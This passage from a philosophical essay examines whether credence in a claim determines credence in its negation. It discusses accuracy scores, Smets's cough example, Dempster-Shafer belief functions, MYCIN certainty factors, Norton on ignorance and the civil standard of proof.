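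The assumption is strong because it protects only coherent credences. Joyce defends it by appeal to known chances. Someone who knows that the chance of rain is exactly 0.7, and knows nothing else relevant, could reasonably have credences of 0.7 in rain and 0.3 in no rain, so a score should not rule those credences out in advance. No similar case supports credences of 0.6 in both claims, provided that the chances of rain and no rain always sum to one. People who think that weak evidence can justify low credence in both claims will object to using chances to decide which credences to protect.

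#### Lindley's result on other scores

In 1982 Lindley asked what happens if the score is not proper. As Joyce restates the theorem, Lindley assumes that penalties add up and are smooth, and that they fall as credence in a true claim rises and rise as credence in a false one rises. There are also some conditions on what happens near 0 and 1. Write s₁ for the penalty if the claim is true and s₀ for the penalty if it is false. Then no rival beats a set of credences only if the numbers

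p = s₀′(x) / (s₀′(x) − s₁′(x))

obey the laws of probability. (The dashes mark derivatives.) This p is the probability for which x has the lowest expected penalty. An improper score makes it pay to distort one's probabilities, and the formula undoes the distortion.

This can break the complement rule if, for example, the penalty is (1 − x)² for a true claim but only x²/4 for a false one. Someone with credence 0.5 in both rain and no rain has a total penalty of 0.25 + 0.0625, or about 0.31, whatever the weather. Someone with credence 0.8 in both has a lower penalty, 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20, and no other pair of credences does better in both cases. The formula becomes p = x/(4 − 3x), which turns 0.8 into 0.5. Under this score, the person with credence 0.8 in both claims therefore seems to think rain and no rain equally likely, but to record this on an unusual scale.

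Some improper scores do not have this effect. If a score treats truth and falsehood alike, so that credence x in a true claim has the same penalty as 1 − x in a false one, then p for 1 − x is one minus p for x. If different credences also have different values of p, then the values for a claim and its negation can sum to one only if x + y = 1. The complement rule therefore still holds for a claim and its negation, but additivity may fail for more than two possibilities. For example, if we cube the errors instead of squaring them and there are three equally likely results, credence 1/3 in each has a penalty of about 0.370, while credence 0.414 in each has a penalty of about 0.343 whichever result occurs.

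*Scoring rules* makes the related objection that the accuracy argument's original proof requires an exponent of exactly 2 and fails at 2.01 or 1.99. This is correct about the proof, but it overstates how much depends on the exponent. With an exponent of 2.01, the unbeatable credence in each of the three results is about 0.335 instead of 0.333, and the complement rule for a single pair does not change.

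A score that treats truth and falsehood differently is a bigger threat, and Ben Levinstein has given a reason to use one. Being right matters more for some claims than for others, and how much it matters may depend on what is true. Claims about my brother's well-being matter a great deal if I have a brother and hardly at all if I do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the dominance result holds when each claim's importance is fixed but fails when it depends on what is true. A defender has to say that importance is distinct from accuracy. This is plausible, but it means that the argument covers only accuracy, not everything that makes a belief worth having.

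### Does a sure improvement make a belief irrational?

Even if we agree on a measure of error, we need a further argument to show that people are irrational when other credences are sure to be more accurate than theirs. Aaron Bronfman objected that different reasonable scores may favor different improvements, and that credences sure to be more accurate under one score might turn out less accurate under another. Suppose someone has credence 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails for a trick coin. Under the Brier score, the coherent credences that are sure to beat theirs put heads between about 0.526 and 0.570. Under the logarithmic score, the range is about 0.529 to 0.576. These ranges overlap, but the theorems do not guarantee that one set of credences will be an improvement under every reasonable score. Joyce answers that the objection has force only if no single score is correct in a given context.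 Joyce also denies that the argument gives advice, because people do not choose their credences as they choose actions. On this view, the argument can show that a set of beliefs is defective without showing how to fix it.

Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson use the same coin to argue that accuracy can conflict with evidence. Suppose the person knows that the chance of heads is 0.7. Every pair of credences that is sure to be more accurate than theirs under the Brier score has a credence in heads below 0.7, so adopting any of them would mean abandoning the credence that matches the evidence. This would be a good reason to keep the original credences if the evidence concerned only heads. But someone who knows that the chance of heads is 0.7 can work out that the chance of tails is 0.3. Their credence of 0.6 in tails is therefore the one that conflicts with the evidence. Lowering it to 0.3 fixes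 the problem, even though the new credences would be less accurate than the originals if the coin landed tails (a Brier score of 0.98 against 0.65).

Hilary Greaves and Michael Caie raise a different problem, about beliefs that affect their own truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with a mind reader who controls whether A is true. If your credences are exactly 0.99 in A and 0.005 in ¬A, the mind reader makes A true. With any other credences, the mind reader makes A false if your credence in A is above 0.5 and true otherwise. The nearest coherent credences, 0.9925 and 0.0075, have a slightly lower, and so better, Brier score whether A is true or false. But if you adopted them, A would be false and your score would be about 1.97, compared with 0.000125 if you kept the credences that break the rule.

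Joyce and Pettigrew accept that this is a real exception to the rule. Jason Konek and Levinstein do not, because they think beliefs should fit the world while actions aim to change it, so different principles apply to them. Caie and Selim Berker conclude that we should give up the accuracy argument. Joyce and Pettigrew's response seems enough for the ordinary complement rule, since tomorrow's weather, for example, does not depend on what anyone thinks about it.

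The accuracy argument also assumes what Joyce calls the Alethic Principle, that a rational person's credence in a claim is their best estimate of its truth value, 1 for true and 0 for false. On this view, someone with credences of 0.2 in rain and 0.1 in no rain has made estimates that add up to 0.3, when the truth values must add up to 1. But a person might use 0.2 and 0.1 to record how far their evidence supports each claim. If they have hardly any evidence about the weather, both numbers should be small, and the distance from 0.2 to 1 doesn't measure a mistake. The ticket argument has the same limit, because this person isn't committed to selling a ticket on rain for 0.20.

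## Can evidence raise belief in a claim without lowering belief in its negation?

Philippe Smets, a researcher on uncertain reasoning in Brussels, thought belief itself should measure how far the evidence supports a claim, so that belief in a claim and belief in its negation could both be low. In May 1999 he gave an example during a discussion of Cox's premises on a mailing list for researchers on uncertainty in artificial intelligence.

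Smets (1999), in *About Cox approach*, imagines a man behind a door. We know only that he is male, and then we hear him cough. Coughing is very common among people without lung cancer and even more common among people with it, so most people agree that our belief that he has lung cancer should rise slightly. If belief in a claim and belief in its negation must sum to one, our belief that he does not have it should fall slightly. Smets rejected this because he already had some belief that the man did not have lung cancer, and he did not think a cough should reduce it.

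Smets admired Cox's axioms but thought Jaynes had hardly defended the one about negation. Jaynes says only that credence in ¬A must depend "in some way" on credence in A. Smets replied that this could be a weaker requirement, such as that the two beliefs sum to at most one.

Van Horn replied that Smets's position seemed inconsistent with deductive logic. He argued that exactly one of A and ¬A is true, so any evidence for A is evidence against ¬A. If belief in A rises to certainty, belief in ¬A must fall until we are certain that it is false. He concluded that we could raise one belief without lowering the other only if we thought that A and ¬A might both be true.

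That last step does not follow, as Kathryn Laskey (1999), who does not advocate Smets's approach, pointed out on the list. Suppose we use "belief" for how far anyone has established a claim, and nobody has proved or disproved a certain conjecture. Belief in the conjecture and belief in its negation are both 0. If someone proves the conjecture, the first rises to 1 and the second stays at 0, and we never have to think that both might be true.

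### Belief functions

Laskey was explaining belief functions, which Glenn Shafer developed in the 1970s from work by Arthur Dempster. A probability function divides belief among individual possibilities, but a belief function can also assign some of it to a set of possibilities without dividing it among them. These shares of belief, called masses, sum to one. Bel(A) is the total mass on sets that lie entirely inside A. The upper belief in A is 1 − Bel(¬A), the total mass on sets that overlap A.

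Gordon and Shortliffe's *The Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* gives a simplified example of a patient with jaundice, in which the jaundice has four possible causes: hepatitis, cirrhosis, gallstones and pancreatic cancer. Suppose the findings support a cause inside the liver (hepatitis or cirrhosis) to degree 0.6, but do not favour either of the two. We put a mass of 0.6 on the set of those two causes and the remaining 0.4 on the set of all four. Belief in a liver cause is then 0.6. Belief in hepatitis is 0, because no mass is on hepatitis alone, and belief in a cause outside the liver is also 0. The complement rule would require belief in a cause outside the liver to be 0.4.

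Laskey suggested some numbers for the man behind the door. The uncommitted mass is the part that supports neither cancer nor its absence.

| | Belief in cancer | Belief in no cancer | Uncommitted mass | Upper belief in cancer | Upper belief in no cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cough | 0.000001 | 0.95 | 0.049999 | 0.05 | 0.999999 |
| After the cough | 0.00001 | 0.95 | 0.04999 | 0.05 | 0.99999 |

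Belief in cancer grows tenfold while belief in no cancer stays the same, because all the extra belief comes from the uncommitted mass. But the upper belief in no cancer falls by 0.000009, as much as belief in cancer rises. Any rise in Bel(A) lowers the upper belief in ¬A by the same amount, because that upper belief is defined as 1 − Bel(A).

So Van Horn's principle that evidence for A is evidence against ¬A still holds if "against" means lowering the upper belief in ¬A. Belief in cancer can rise to 0.05 without lowering the 0.95 belief in no cancer, but any further rise must lower it because no uncommitted mass is left.

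### What happens when the evidence conflicts

Laskey chose these numbers as an illustration. They do not come from Dempster's rule, the standard method for combining evidence. To combine two independent pieces of evidence with this rule, we multiply each mass from the first by each mass from the second and assign the product to the overlap of the two sets.

Gordon and Shortliffe apply the rule to a patient with an infection. One finding supports the bacterium *Pseudomonas* to degree 0.4, and another supports its absence to degree 0.8. This gives four products:

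| | Second finding: absent (0.8) | Second finding: uncommitted (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| First finding: present (0.4) | Conflict, 0.32 | Present, 0.08 |
| First finding: uncommitted (0.6) | Absent, 0.48 | Uncommitted, 0.12 |

*Pseudomonas* cannot be both present and absent, so we discard the 0.32 and divide the other products by the remaining 0.68. Belief that *Pseudomonas* is present becomes 0.118. The evidence for *Pseudomonas* has lowered belief in its absence from 0.8 to 0.706.

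The same thing happens with the cough. If belief in no cancer starts at 0.95, Dempster's rule can raise belief in cancer from 0.000001 to 0.00001 only if the cough supports cancer to degree 0.00018 or so. Belief in no cancer then falls by about 0.0000086, so about 95% of the new belief in cancer comes from belief in no cancer and only 5% from the uncommitted mass. In general, if new evidence supports only A, to degree s, and belief in ¬A starts at b, the rule changes b to

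b(1 − s)/(1 − bs),

which is lower than b unless b is 0 or 1. Smets said that he already had some belief that the man did not have cancer, so Dempster's rule reduces this belief just as he thought the cough should not.

*Practical Uses of Belief Functions* (2013) lists several other combination rules, and Smets could choose one that draws new belief only from the uncommitted mass. He would then have to explain why evidence should never reduce belief already committed. This would be odd as a general policy, because we could not change our minds when strong evidence for A arrives after weak evidence for ¬A.

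Smets is right about cases in which belief in the negation starts at 0. He gives one in *The Transferable Belief Model and Other Interpretations of Dempster-Shafer's Model*. An officer picks one of three soldiers at random to guard one of three posts. The first soldier always goes to post 1 or post 2, the second may go to any post, and the third always goes to post 1. We know nothing else about how they choose.

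Each soldier has a mass of 1/3, which goes to the set of posts where that soldier might be. Only the third soldier is certain to be at post 1, so belief that the guard is at post 1 is 1/3. No soldier is certain to be elsewhere, so belief that the guard is not at post 1 is 0. We then learn that post 2 is empty. If the officer picked the first soldier, that soldier must be at post 1, so the first soldier's mass moves to post 1. Belief that the guard is at post 1 rises to 2/3, while belief that the guard is not there stays at 0. Smets calls his theory the transferable belief model because new evidence moves mass to smaller sets in this way.

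### The cough in terms of probabilities

A Bayesian updates on the cough using known or estimated rates of coughing among men with and without lung cancer. Suppose one man in a thousand has lung cancer, 60% of men with lung cancer cough, and 30% of other men do. Out of 100,000 men, 100 have lung cancer and 60 of them cough. Of the other 99,900, 29,970 cough. So 60 of the 30,030 coughing men have lung cancer, or about 0.002. The cough therefore raises credence in cancer from 0.001 to about 0.002 and lowers credence in no cancer from 0.999 to about 0.998.

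Smets assumes that coughing is more common among men with cancer than among men without it. It must then be less common among men without cancer than among all men, so a cough has to count slightly against being free of cancer. In his example, 30% of men without cancer cough, compared with 30.03% of all men, so a cough lowers the probability of being free of cancer only from 0.999 to 0.998. A fall that small is hard to notice, which may explain much of the example's appeal.

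It also matters why, before the cough, Smets believed the man did not have cancer. If he believed it because few men have lung cancer, he was relying on the same kind of information as the Bayesian, and it is hard to see what is wrong with moving from 0.999 to 0.998. If he had no such information, his belief in no cancer should presumably have been 0, and the cough could not have reduced it.

### Support and overall credence

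Some doctors made a similar objection in the 1970s. MYCIN, a computer program that advised on bacterial infections, used rules that its developers had collected from experts. Each rule had a number for how strongly certain findings supported a conclusion. In 1975 Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan published the model behind these numbers, called certainty factors. According to Gordon and Shortliffe, one of its aims was to reflect the idea that evidence partly in favour of a hypothesis should often not count as evidence partly against it. A doctor who says some findings support a streptococcal infection to degree 0.7 may strongly deny that the same findings support its absence to degree 0.3.

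The doctor is right, but this is not an objection to the complement rule. How strongly evidence supports a claim is different from how credible the claim is overall. The cough doubles the odds of cancer but leaves its probability at only 0.002. So one doctor can say that the cough supports a diagnosis of cancer, and another can say that the man almost certainly does not have cancer, without disagreeing. The complement rule applies to overall credences, so if 0.7 measures support, the rule does not imply that the findings support the negation to degree 0.3.

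Adams's *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* interprets the support that evidence gives a hypothesis in MYCIN as the proportion by which the evidence reduces the probability of the negation. If the evidence raises the probability of a hypothesis from 0.8 to 0.9, the probability of the negation falls from 0.2 to 0.1, so the support is 0.5. If it raises the probability of another hypothesis from 0.2 to 0.8, the probability of the negation falls from 0.8 to 0.2, so the support is 0.75. A similar measure counts evidence against the hypothesis, and the certainty factor is the first measure minus the second.

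On these definitions, evidence for a hypothesis is always evidence against its negation to the same degree. If the certainty factor for a streptococcal infection is 0.7, the factor for its absence is −0.7, and the two sum to zero. The doctor is then right that the second number should not be 0.3. But the definitions don't support Smets, because on them "a cough supports cancer" just means that the cough makes the absence of cancer less probable.

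Adams used the two hypotheses to criticize MYCIN, which ranked hypotheses for further action by their certainty factors. The second hypothesis has the higher certainty factor, but the first is more probable. This seems a fair criticism of the program, because doctors should act on how credible a diagnosis is, not on how much the latest findings have raised its credibility.

Adams also showed that much of the model follows from probability theory if the pieces of evidence are independent. MYCIN combined supports of 0.4 and 0.7 into 1 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.82, as does Dempster's rule. But independence limits the numbers that experts can give. If a hypothesis has probability 1/11 and one finding supports it to degree 0.7, a second finding that is independent in the way Adams assumes can support it to degree 0.04 at most, approximately. Any more would push the probability above one. Adams suggested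 that MYCIN worked well despite these problems because its chains of reasoning were short and its hypotheses simple. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, David Heckerman and Shortliffe later argued that belief networks, which are based on probability theory, overcome many of the model's limitations.

### Possibility and necessity

Possibility theory also gives each claim two measures, possibility and necessity. The necessity of A is one minus the possibility of ¬A. Van Horn quotes Dubois and Prade as saying that we need both to describe our uncertainty about A.

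Suppose the possibility of cancer is 0.05 and the possibility of no cancer is 1. The necessity of cancer is then 0, and the necessity of no cancer is 0.95. A cough might raise the possibility of cancer to 0.06 and leave the possibility of no cancer at 1. Smets's intuition therefore holds for possibility, but the necessity of no cancer must fall to 0.94.

Laskey's numbers for the cough cannot be necessities in possibility theory, because at least one of A and ¬A must have possibility 1, which gives the other necessity 0. The necessity of cancer therefore cannot rise above 0 until the necessity of no cancer has fallen to 0. This seems to fit Smets's example poorly, since he wants to believe in cancer a little more while still believing quite strongly in its absence.

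### Is the disagreement about one number or two?

Smets replied to Van Horn that if belief in A is 1, belief in ¬A is 0, but that belief in ¬A can be 0 without belief in A being 1. Van Horn concluded that they were using "degree of belief" for "two entirely different concepts". In Cox's theorem, the lowest value means that a claim is certainly false, so its negation must be certainly true. For Smets, 0 means only that nothing supports the claim. Van Horn stood by his argument for theories that represent belief in a claim by one number, and said he had no opinion on theories that use more than one. He asked whether Smets's real objection was to using a single number.

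Shafer would probably have said yes. He wrote that Bel(A) does not show how much a person doubts A, and that a fuller description also includes Bel(¬A). But Smets insists that his model measures belief with a single number, Bel, and is not a theory of upper and lower probabilities. Like Cox, he gives one number to A and one to ¬A. He and Cox disagree about whether the first number fixes the second. Counting the numbers does not settle this, since we can describe Smets's theory as giving two numbers to each claim or one number to each of two claims.

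Paul Snow said that the example evokes at least two feelings. One is that the evidence bears on only one of the alternatives, and the other is an awareness that exactly one of them is true, which has little to do with the evidence. Snow thought that belief might be simple enough in structure for one number to describe, but that this was an empirical question. In his view, Cox showed that probability describes something important about belief and did not claim that the description was complete. Snow compared this with Newton's physics, which is valuable though incomplete. Snow seems right about what Cox proved, but facts about how people's beliefs are structured would not show how a rational person should change them when a stranger coughs.

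#### Belief as the chance that the evidence proves a claim

According to Smets, the computer scientist Judea Pearl interprets Bel(A), the degree of belief in A, as the probability that A is provable, not the probability that A is true. Laskey's *Belief in Belief Functions* describes an example of the kind Shafer favours, in which a spy tries to find out whether the enemy will attack at dawn and sends us a coded message. The spy used the first code with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3. The message is "BANANA", which means "I could not find out" in the first code and "no attack" in the second. Belief in no attack is therefore 2/3, belief in an attack is 0, and the remaining 1/3 is uncommitted.

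On Pearl's interpretation, these numbers do not violate the complement rule. "The message shows that there will be an attack" and "The message shows that there will be no attack" are not negations of each other, because the message may show neither. The negation of the second claim is "The message does not show that there will be no attack", which has probability 1/3. Two people could therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about whether to call 2/3 a belief.

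A Bayesian will still object that the 2/3 leaves out relevant information. The probability that the spy meant "no attack" also depends on how likely the spy was to discover this. If discovering it and failing to find out were equally likely beforehand, the odds after the message are 2 to 1 that the spy meant "no attack", which matches the belief function. Laskey then changes the first code so that "BANANA" means either "no attack" or "I could not find out". The odds become 3 to 1, because a spy who discovered that there would be no attack would now have sent "BANANA" in either code. The belief function still gives 2/3, since the first code still does not settle the question. Defenders of belief functions reply that if it makes no sense to assign a probability to what the spy found, we need not accept what such probabilities would imply.

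In a related discussion, Rolf Haenni (1999) supposed that a match has a 0.9 probability of being cancelled if it rains and 0.8 if it does not, and that we have no view about the weather. Dempster's rule gives a belief in cancellation of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, the chance that cancellation follows in both kinds of weather. Belief that the match will go ahead is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so the upper belief in cancellation is 1 − 0.02 = 0.98. Haenni thought this made perfect sense.

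The value 0.72 makes sense if it is the chance that what we know is enough to establish cancellation. But it would be a strange credence, because our belief will rise to at least 0.8 whatever the weather turns out to be, and anyone who knows this has good reason to be at least 0.8 confident now. Smets could not explain the low number as a chance of provability, because he denied that his model involves any underlying probabilities and took it to measure how strongly a person believes something. On his reading, the example is a serious problem.

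### What the second number buys in decisions

Smets held that people have beliefs at one level, where belief functions represent them, and act on them at another, which he called pignistic, from the Latin for a wager. To get the probabilities we should bet with, we divide each mass equally among the possibilities in its set. For the man behind the door, this splits the uncommitted mass between cancer and no cancer, so the betting probability of cancer is about 0.025. The cough raises that probability by 0.0000045 and lowers the betting probability of no cancer by the same amount. These betting probabilities therefore obey the complement rule, and the cough does count against no cancer when Smets has to act.

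The extra information in a belief function makes no difference to a single bet, but it can affect later ones. Smets (1999), in *Bayesian Networks and Belief Functions*, compares a coin we know is fair with one we know nothing about. The belief in heads is 0.5 for the first and 0 for the second, but the betting probability is 0.5 for both. If each coin then lands heads seven times in ten tosses, we should still bet at 0.5 on the fair coin, but at about 0.7 on the other.

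Bayesians can get this result and keep the complement rule by spreading their credence over the possible chances of heads, as Laskey prefers to do. If they spread it evenly, their credence in heads starts at 0.5 and rises to 8/12, or about 0.67, after the ten tosses. Halpern, in a message that Alex Kozlov (1999) quotes, made a similar comparison using a million tosses. If we know the coin is fair, we should be practically certain it will land heads between 450,000 and 550,000 times. If we know nothing about its chance of heads, we have no such confidence, and with an even spread our credence would be about 0.1. Credences about other claims therefore reflect the difference between the coins, so credence in heads does not need a second number.

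Van Horn had asked for cases in which belief functions give better results than probability. In the soldiers example the two lead to different bets, but the belief-function results are arguably worse. Before we look at the posts, the betting probabilities are 11/18 for post 1, 5/18 for post 2 and 2/18 for post 3. When we see that post 2 is empty, Smets transfers the masses and then divides them again, which gives 5/6 for post 1. A Bayesian who started with the same probabilities would get (11/18)/(13/18) = 11/13, which is slightly higher. The two answers differ because the Bayesian also revises how likely each soldier is to be on duty, whereas Smets leaves all three at 1/3. The third soldier never goes to post 2, so finding it empty raises that soldier's probability to 6/13 and lowers the second soldier's to 4/13. Only the second soldier could be at post 3, so post 1 becomes more probable.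 Isaac Levi had criticised belief functions along these lines, and Smets replied that nobody had assigned probabilities to the soldiers' choices of post.

But the bets treat each soldier as equally likely to choose any of the posts open to them, and a bookmaker can exploit this. Suppose someone follows Smets's method and will learn whether post 2 is empty. They will pay 11/13 for a ticket that pays 1 if the guard is at post 1, with their money back if the guard is at post 2. They will also sell the bookmaker, for 0.0056, a ticket that pays 0.02 if the guard is at post 2. If post 2 is empty, they will sell the first ticket back for 5/6 and lose about 0.007 overall. If the guard is at post 2, they will lose about 0.014. Smets could answer that a betting rate "tells us how we bet", not what we believe, so the loss is no objection to the beliefs. The loss is still an objection to his method for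 making decisions with those beliefs.

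## Can it be reasonable to have little credence in both a claim and its negation?

One of Shafer's arguments for belief functions concerns people who start with almost no evidence. In *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* (1976), he asks whether there is life in orbit around the star Sirius. Some scientists may know something relevant, but most of us would admit that we know nothing about it.

### Life around Sirius

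Suppose we list two possibilities, that there is life around Sirius and that there is not. We have no reason to favour either, so we give each a credence of 1/2. Then someone asks whether Sirius has planets, and we list three possibilities instead: life, planets without life, and no planets. Again we have no reason to favour any, so each gets 1/3. Our credence in life has dropped from 1/2 to 1/3, although we have learned nothing about Sirius.

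Shafer avoids this by assigning all our belief to the list as a whole and none to any single entry. Belief in life and belief in no life are then both 0, whichever list we use.

The example does not by itself count against the complement rule, because credences in life and no life sum to one on both the first list (1/2 and 1/2) and the second (1/3 and 2/3). The conflict arises when we combine additivity with the rule that we should be equally confident in possibilities we have no reason to distinguish. Keynes named this rule the principle of indifference in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921).

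Van Horn replies that the two lists reflect different information, because the longer one has no entry for life without planets. He thinks this reply began with Jaynes, though he could not find where. Someone who did not know that life needs planets would have to list four cases: life with planets, life without planets, planets without life, and neither. Two of the four include life, so their credence in life would be 1/2. Learning that life needs planets would rule out the second case and leave life in one of the remaining three, so their credence would drop to 1/3.

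This removes the contradiction, but Shafer's readers already knew that life needs planets, so by this reply they should never have chosen 1/2. Suppose we also ask whether Sirius has a rocky planet, and all we know about rocky planets is that they are planets. There are now five cases. In one there are no planets, and the other four have planets but differ in whether there is life and whether any planet is rocky. Life is true in two of the five, so our credence rises from 1/3 to 2/5. It is hard to believe that the meaning of "rocky planet" is evidence for life around Sirius. This reply accounts for how two people could reasonably hold different credences, but not for which list of cases we should use. Van Horn concedes that Bayesians have too many ways of representing ignorance and have not agreed on one.

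Shafer (2016), in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, says that a list of possibilities must be detailed enough to represent what we learn from the evidence. If the evidence suggests an inside job, for example, Sherlock Holmes's list must separate insiders from outsiders. This requirement helps only people who have evidence. Belief functions also don't solve the problem for anyone who has to bet. Smets's method divides uncommitted belief equally among the possibilities, so the betting probability of life is 1/2 on the short list and 1/3 on the long one.

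### Two descriptions with the same information

Norton's *Ignorance and Indifference* (2008) uses an example from Richard von Mises in which Jaynes's reply does not work. A glass contains wine and water, and we know only that the ratio of water to wine is between 1/2 and 2. If we spread our credence evenly over this range, our credence that there is more water than wine is 2/3, because two thirds of the range lies above 1. But the ratio of wine to water is also between 1/2 and 2, so the same reasoning gives credence 2/3 that there is more wine than water. Swapping the words "wine" and "water" turns one description into the other, so neither can contain information that the other lacks.

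A Bayesian can use this symmetry to choose the credences. If swapping "water" and "wine" should change nothing, "more water" and "more wine" must each get 1/2, and a suitable distribution of credence over the ratios achieves this. So a single claim and its negation cause no difficulty here, but problems arise when we know so little that several symmetries apply at once.

Suppose we know only that a number x lies between 0 and 1. We could equally well describe it by 1 − x, or by 1 − √(2x − x²), which covers the same range and also gives back x when applied twice. If the first change should make no difference, our credence that x is below 0.2 must equal our credence that it is above 0.8. If the second should make no difference, our credence that x is below 0.2 must also equal our credence that it is above 0.4. So we must be certain that x is not between 0.4 and 0.8. Repeating the argument with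 values other than 0.2 rules out every other part of the range, which is absurd.

Norton concludes that complete ignorance is not a probability distribution. Jaynes admitted in 1973 that a problem can have too many symmetries for any solution to satisfy them all, but in *Probability Theory* he dismissed "complete initial ignorance" as too vague a starting point. Norton calls this circular, since the only evidence of vagueness is that Jaynes's method fails. Jaynes is still partly right, because people seldom know so little. If x is the proportion of wine in a glass, 1 − x is the proportion of water, but 1 − √(2x − x²) has no obvious meaning. That is some reason to respect the symmetry between x and 1 − x and ignore the one between x and 1 − √(2x − x²).

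### One value for everything we are ignorant of

Norton (2007), in *Disbelief as the Dual of Belief*, proposes a different picture of ignorance, on which people are completely ignorant if they favour no claim over its negation, leaving aside claims that are logically certain or impossible. He illustrates this with two code books for numbered messages. Whatever claim a number stands for in one book, it stands for the negation of that claim in the other. Suppose we thought number 6 meant "sea" and then find that, in the book in use, it means "not sea". If we are ignorant enough, our degree of belief in the content of message 6 should not change.

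It follows that all such claims have the same credence, if we also assume that nobody should be more confident of a claim than of something it implies. For example, the claim that there is life implies that there are planets, so credence in life is at most credence in planets. The claim that there are no planets implies that there is no life, so credence in no planets is at most credence in no life. Since each claim has the same credence as its negation, credence in planets is also at most credence in life, and the two must be equal. If neither of two claims implies the other or its negation, we can compare each of them with their conjunction, which implies both.

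Norton calls the common value I, which can be any number strictly between 0 and 1. He says the choice has "no intrinsic meaning". The table sets I at 1/2 and compares the result with the other two treatments of Sirius.

| Claim | Equal credence in three cases | Shafer's belief | Norton's ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life | 1/3 | 0 | 1/2 |
| No life | 2/3 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Planets but no life | 1/3 | 0 | 1/2 |
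| No planets | 1/3 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Life or no life | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Norton's values break additivity. "No life" is true exactly when one of the two claims below it in the table is true, so additivity would require its credence to be 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, not 1/2. The values still obey the complement rule for every claim, since 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 and 1 + 0 = 1. If we set I at 0.3 instead, the credences in life and no life sum to 0.6. This difference is only a matter of scale, because Norton's values represent only comparisons, and rescaling 0.3 to 1/2 changes none of them.

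Shafer and Norton therefore object to different things. Shafer rejects the fixing claim, while Norton keeps both it and the falling claim. Norton criticizes Shafer for the feature that violates both claims, complaining that a belief of 0 is "contextual" because we can't tell whether it means ignorance or disbelief until we look at the negation. He wants a value that means ignorance on its own. He also thinks that low probabilities cannot represent ignorance, because a low credence in a claim forces a high credence in its negation and so amounts to disbelief.

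Norton's state violates the premise about "and" in Cox's theorem, which requires credence in "planets but no life" to rise if credence in planets given no life rises while credence in no life stays the same. Suppose our credence in no life is I, and we would still be ignorant about planets if we learned that there was no life. Our credence in planets given no life is then also I, and so is our credence in "planets but no life". If we were instead certain of planets given no life, our credence in "planets but no life" would still be I.

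Norton's state of ignorance is also least attractive here. A ticket on no life pays whenever a ticket on no planets does, and also pays if there are planets without life. Anyone offered a free choice should take the first ticket, yet Norton's ignorant person is equally confident of the two claims. Norton could answer that equal belief does not require indifference between tickets, but then it is unclear what the belief is for. He accepts that his ignorance value neither adds like a probability nor updates by Bayes' rule. Norton (2007) argues in *Probability Disassembled* that such non-additive values suit reasoning about some indeterministic physical systems. His argument does not support low credence in both an ordinary claim, such as that it will rain, and its negation. To him, a credence of 0.1 in rain and 0.1 in no rain would mean the same as 0.5 in each.

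### Neither side proved

Civil trials provide a more practical version of the argument from ignorance. The plaintiff must usually show that their claim is more probable than not. If this means a probability above 0.5, a plaintiff can win with a probability of 0.501, even though the complement rule then gives the defendant's denial 0.499.

Cohen's *The Probable and the Provable* (1977) discusses this as "the difficulty about negation". Cohen imagines a rodeo at which 499 people paid for admission and 1,000 are in the seats. The organisers issued no tickets, and nobody can say whether a spectator called A paid or climbed the fence. The probability that A did not pay is 0.501, so the organisers should seemingly win their case against A. By the same reasoning they should win against all 1,000 spectators, including the 499 who paid. Cohen proposed giving up the complement rule for proof in court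 and treating a trial as a contest between the strengths of two cases, both of which can be weak.

A probabilist can accept that neither side has proved its case, since a court, like the reader of the spy's message, may lack proof of both a claim and its negation. If there is no evidence and each credence is 1/2, neither is above the threshold, and the plaintiff loses because he has to prove the claim. This doesn't settle the rodeo case, where one credence is just above the threshold. A higher threshold wouldn't help much either. If only ten of the 1,000 people had paid, the probability that A did not pay would be 0.99, but there would still be no evidence about A in particular. Alex Stein's *An Essay on Uncertainty and Fact-Finding in Civil Litigation* (1998) describes an interpretation of the civil standard that excludes such cases. On this interpretation, a claim is more probable than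 not only if substantial evidence specific to the case supports it.

Another approach is for courts to compare the two parties' stories, rather than a claim and its negation, and find for the more plausible one. In *On the Significance of Batting Averages and Strikeout Totals*, Ronald Allen recalls proposing this. He and Michael Pardo developed the idea into relative plausibility theory, which many legal scholars regard as a rival to probability. Lazic (2026), in *Relative Plausibility Versus Probabilism*, argues that the two are compatible because the theory describes what a court has to do and probability describes how to do it consistently. Lazic says that, by Cox's theorem, plausibilities that meet minimal coherence requirements must behave like probabilities, so the ratio of the two stories' plausibilities is the odds of one against the other.

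This argument will not persuade Cohen. He accepts Lazic's requirement that a claim and its negation cannot both be true. But Cox's theorem also requires credence in a claim to determine credence in its negation, and Cohen denies that this holds for proof.

Lazic's comparison of stories does show one way to have little credence in both sides without breaking any rule. The defendant's story is a specific alternative to the plaintiff's, not its negation, so credences in the two need not sum to one. A court might give the plaintiff's story 0.3, the defendant's 0.1, and 0.6 to the possibility that neither is right. The odds favour the plaintiff by 3 to 1, but by the complement rule the court's credence that the plaintiff's story is false is 0.7. A court that finds for the plaintiff on the odds alone would miss that the story it relies on is probably false.

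### Level or weight?

Keynes distinguished two things that having little evidence might affect. The probability of a claim depends on the balance between the evidence for and against it, while what he called the weight depends on how much relevant evidence there is. New relevant evidence can raise or lower the probability, but it always increases the weight.

Keynes also held that a claim and its negation always have equal weight, because evidence that brings us closer to proving one brings us equally close to disproving the other. So both can have low weight, though they can't both have low probability. His example uses two urns. We know that the first contains black and white balls in equal numbers, but we know nothing about the proportions in the second. The probability of drawing a white ball is 1/2 for both urns, but the weight is greater for the first. As with Smets's fair and unknown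 coins, a few trials can change our credence for the second urn but not for the first.

Stability of this kind is a common sign of weight, but the two are different. Someone may be almost certain that a parcel will arrive on Tuesday, and then hear that the van has broken down. They now have more evidence, but their credence is spread over the whole week and may change again with the next piece of news. Keynes made the same point about measurements, where extra evidence can leave us less sure of the value.

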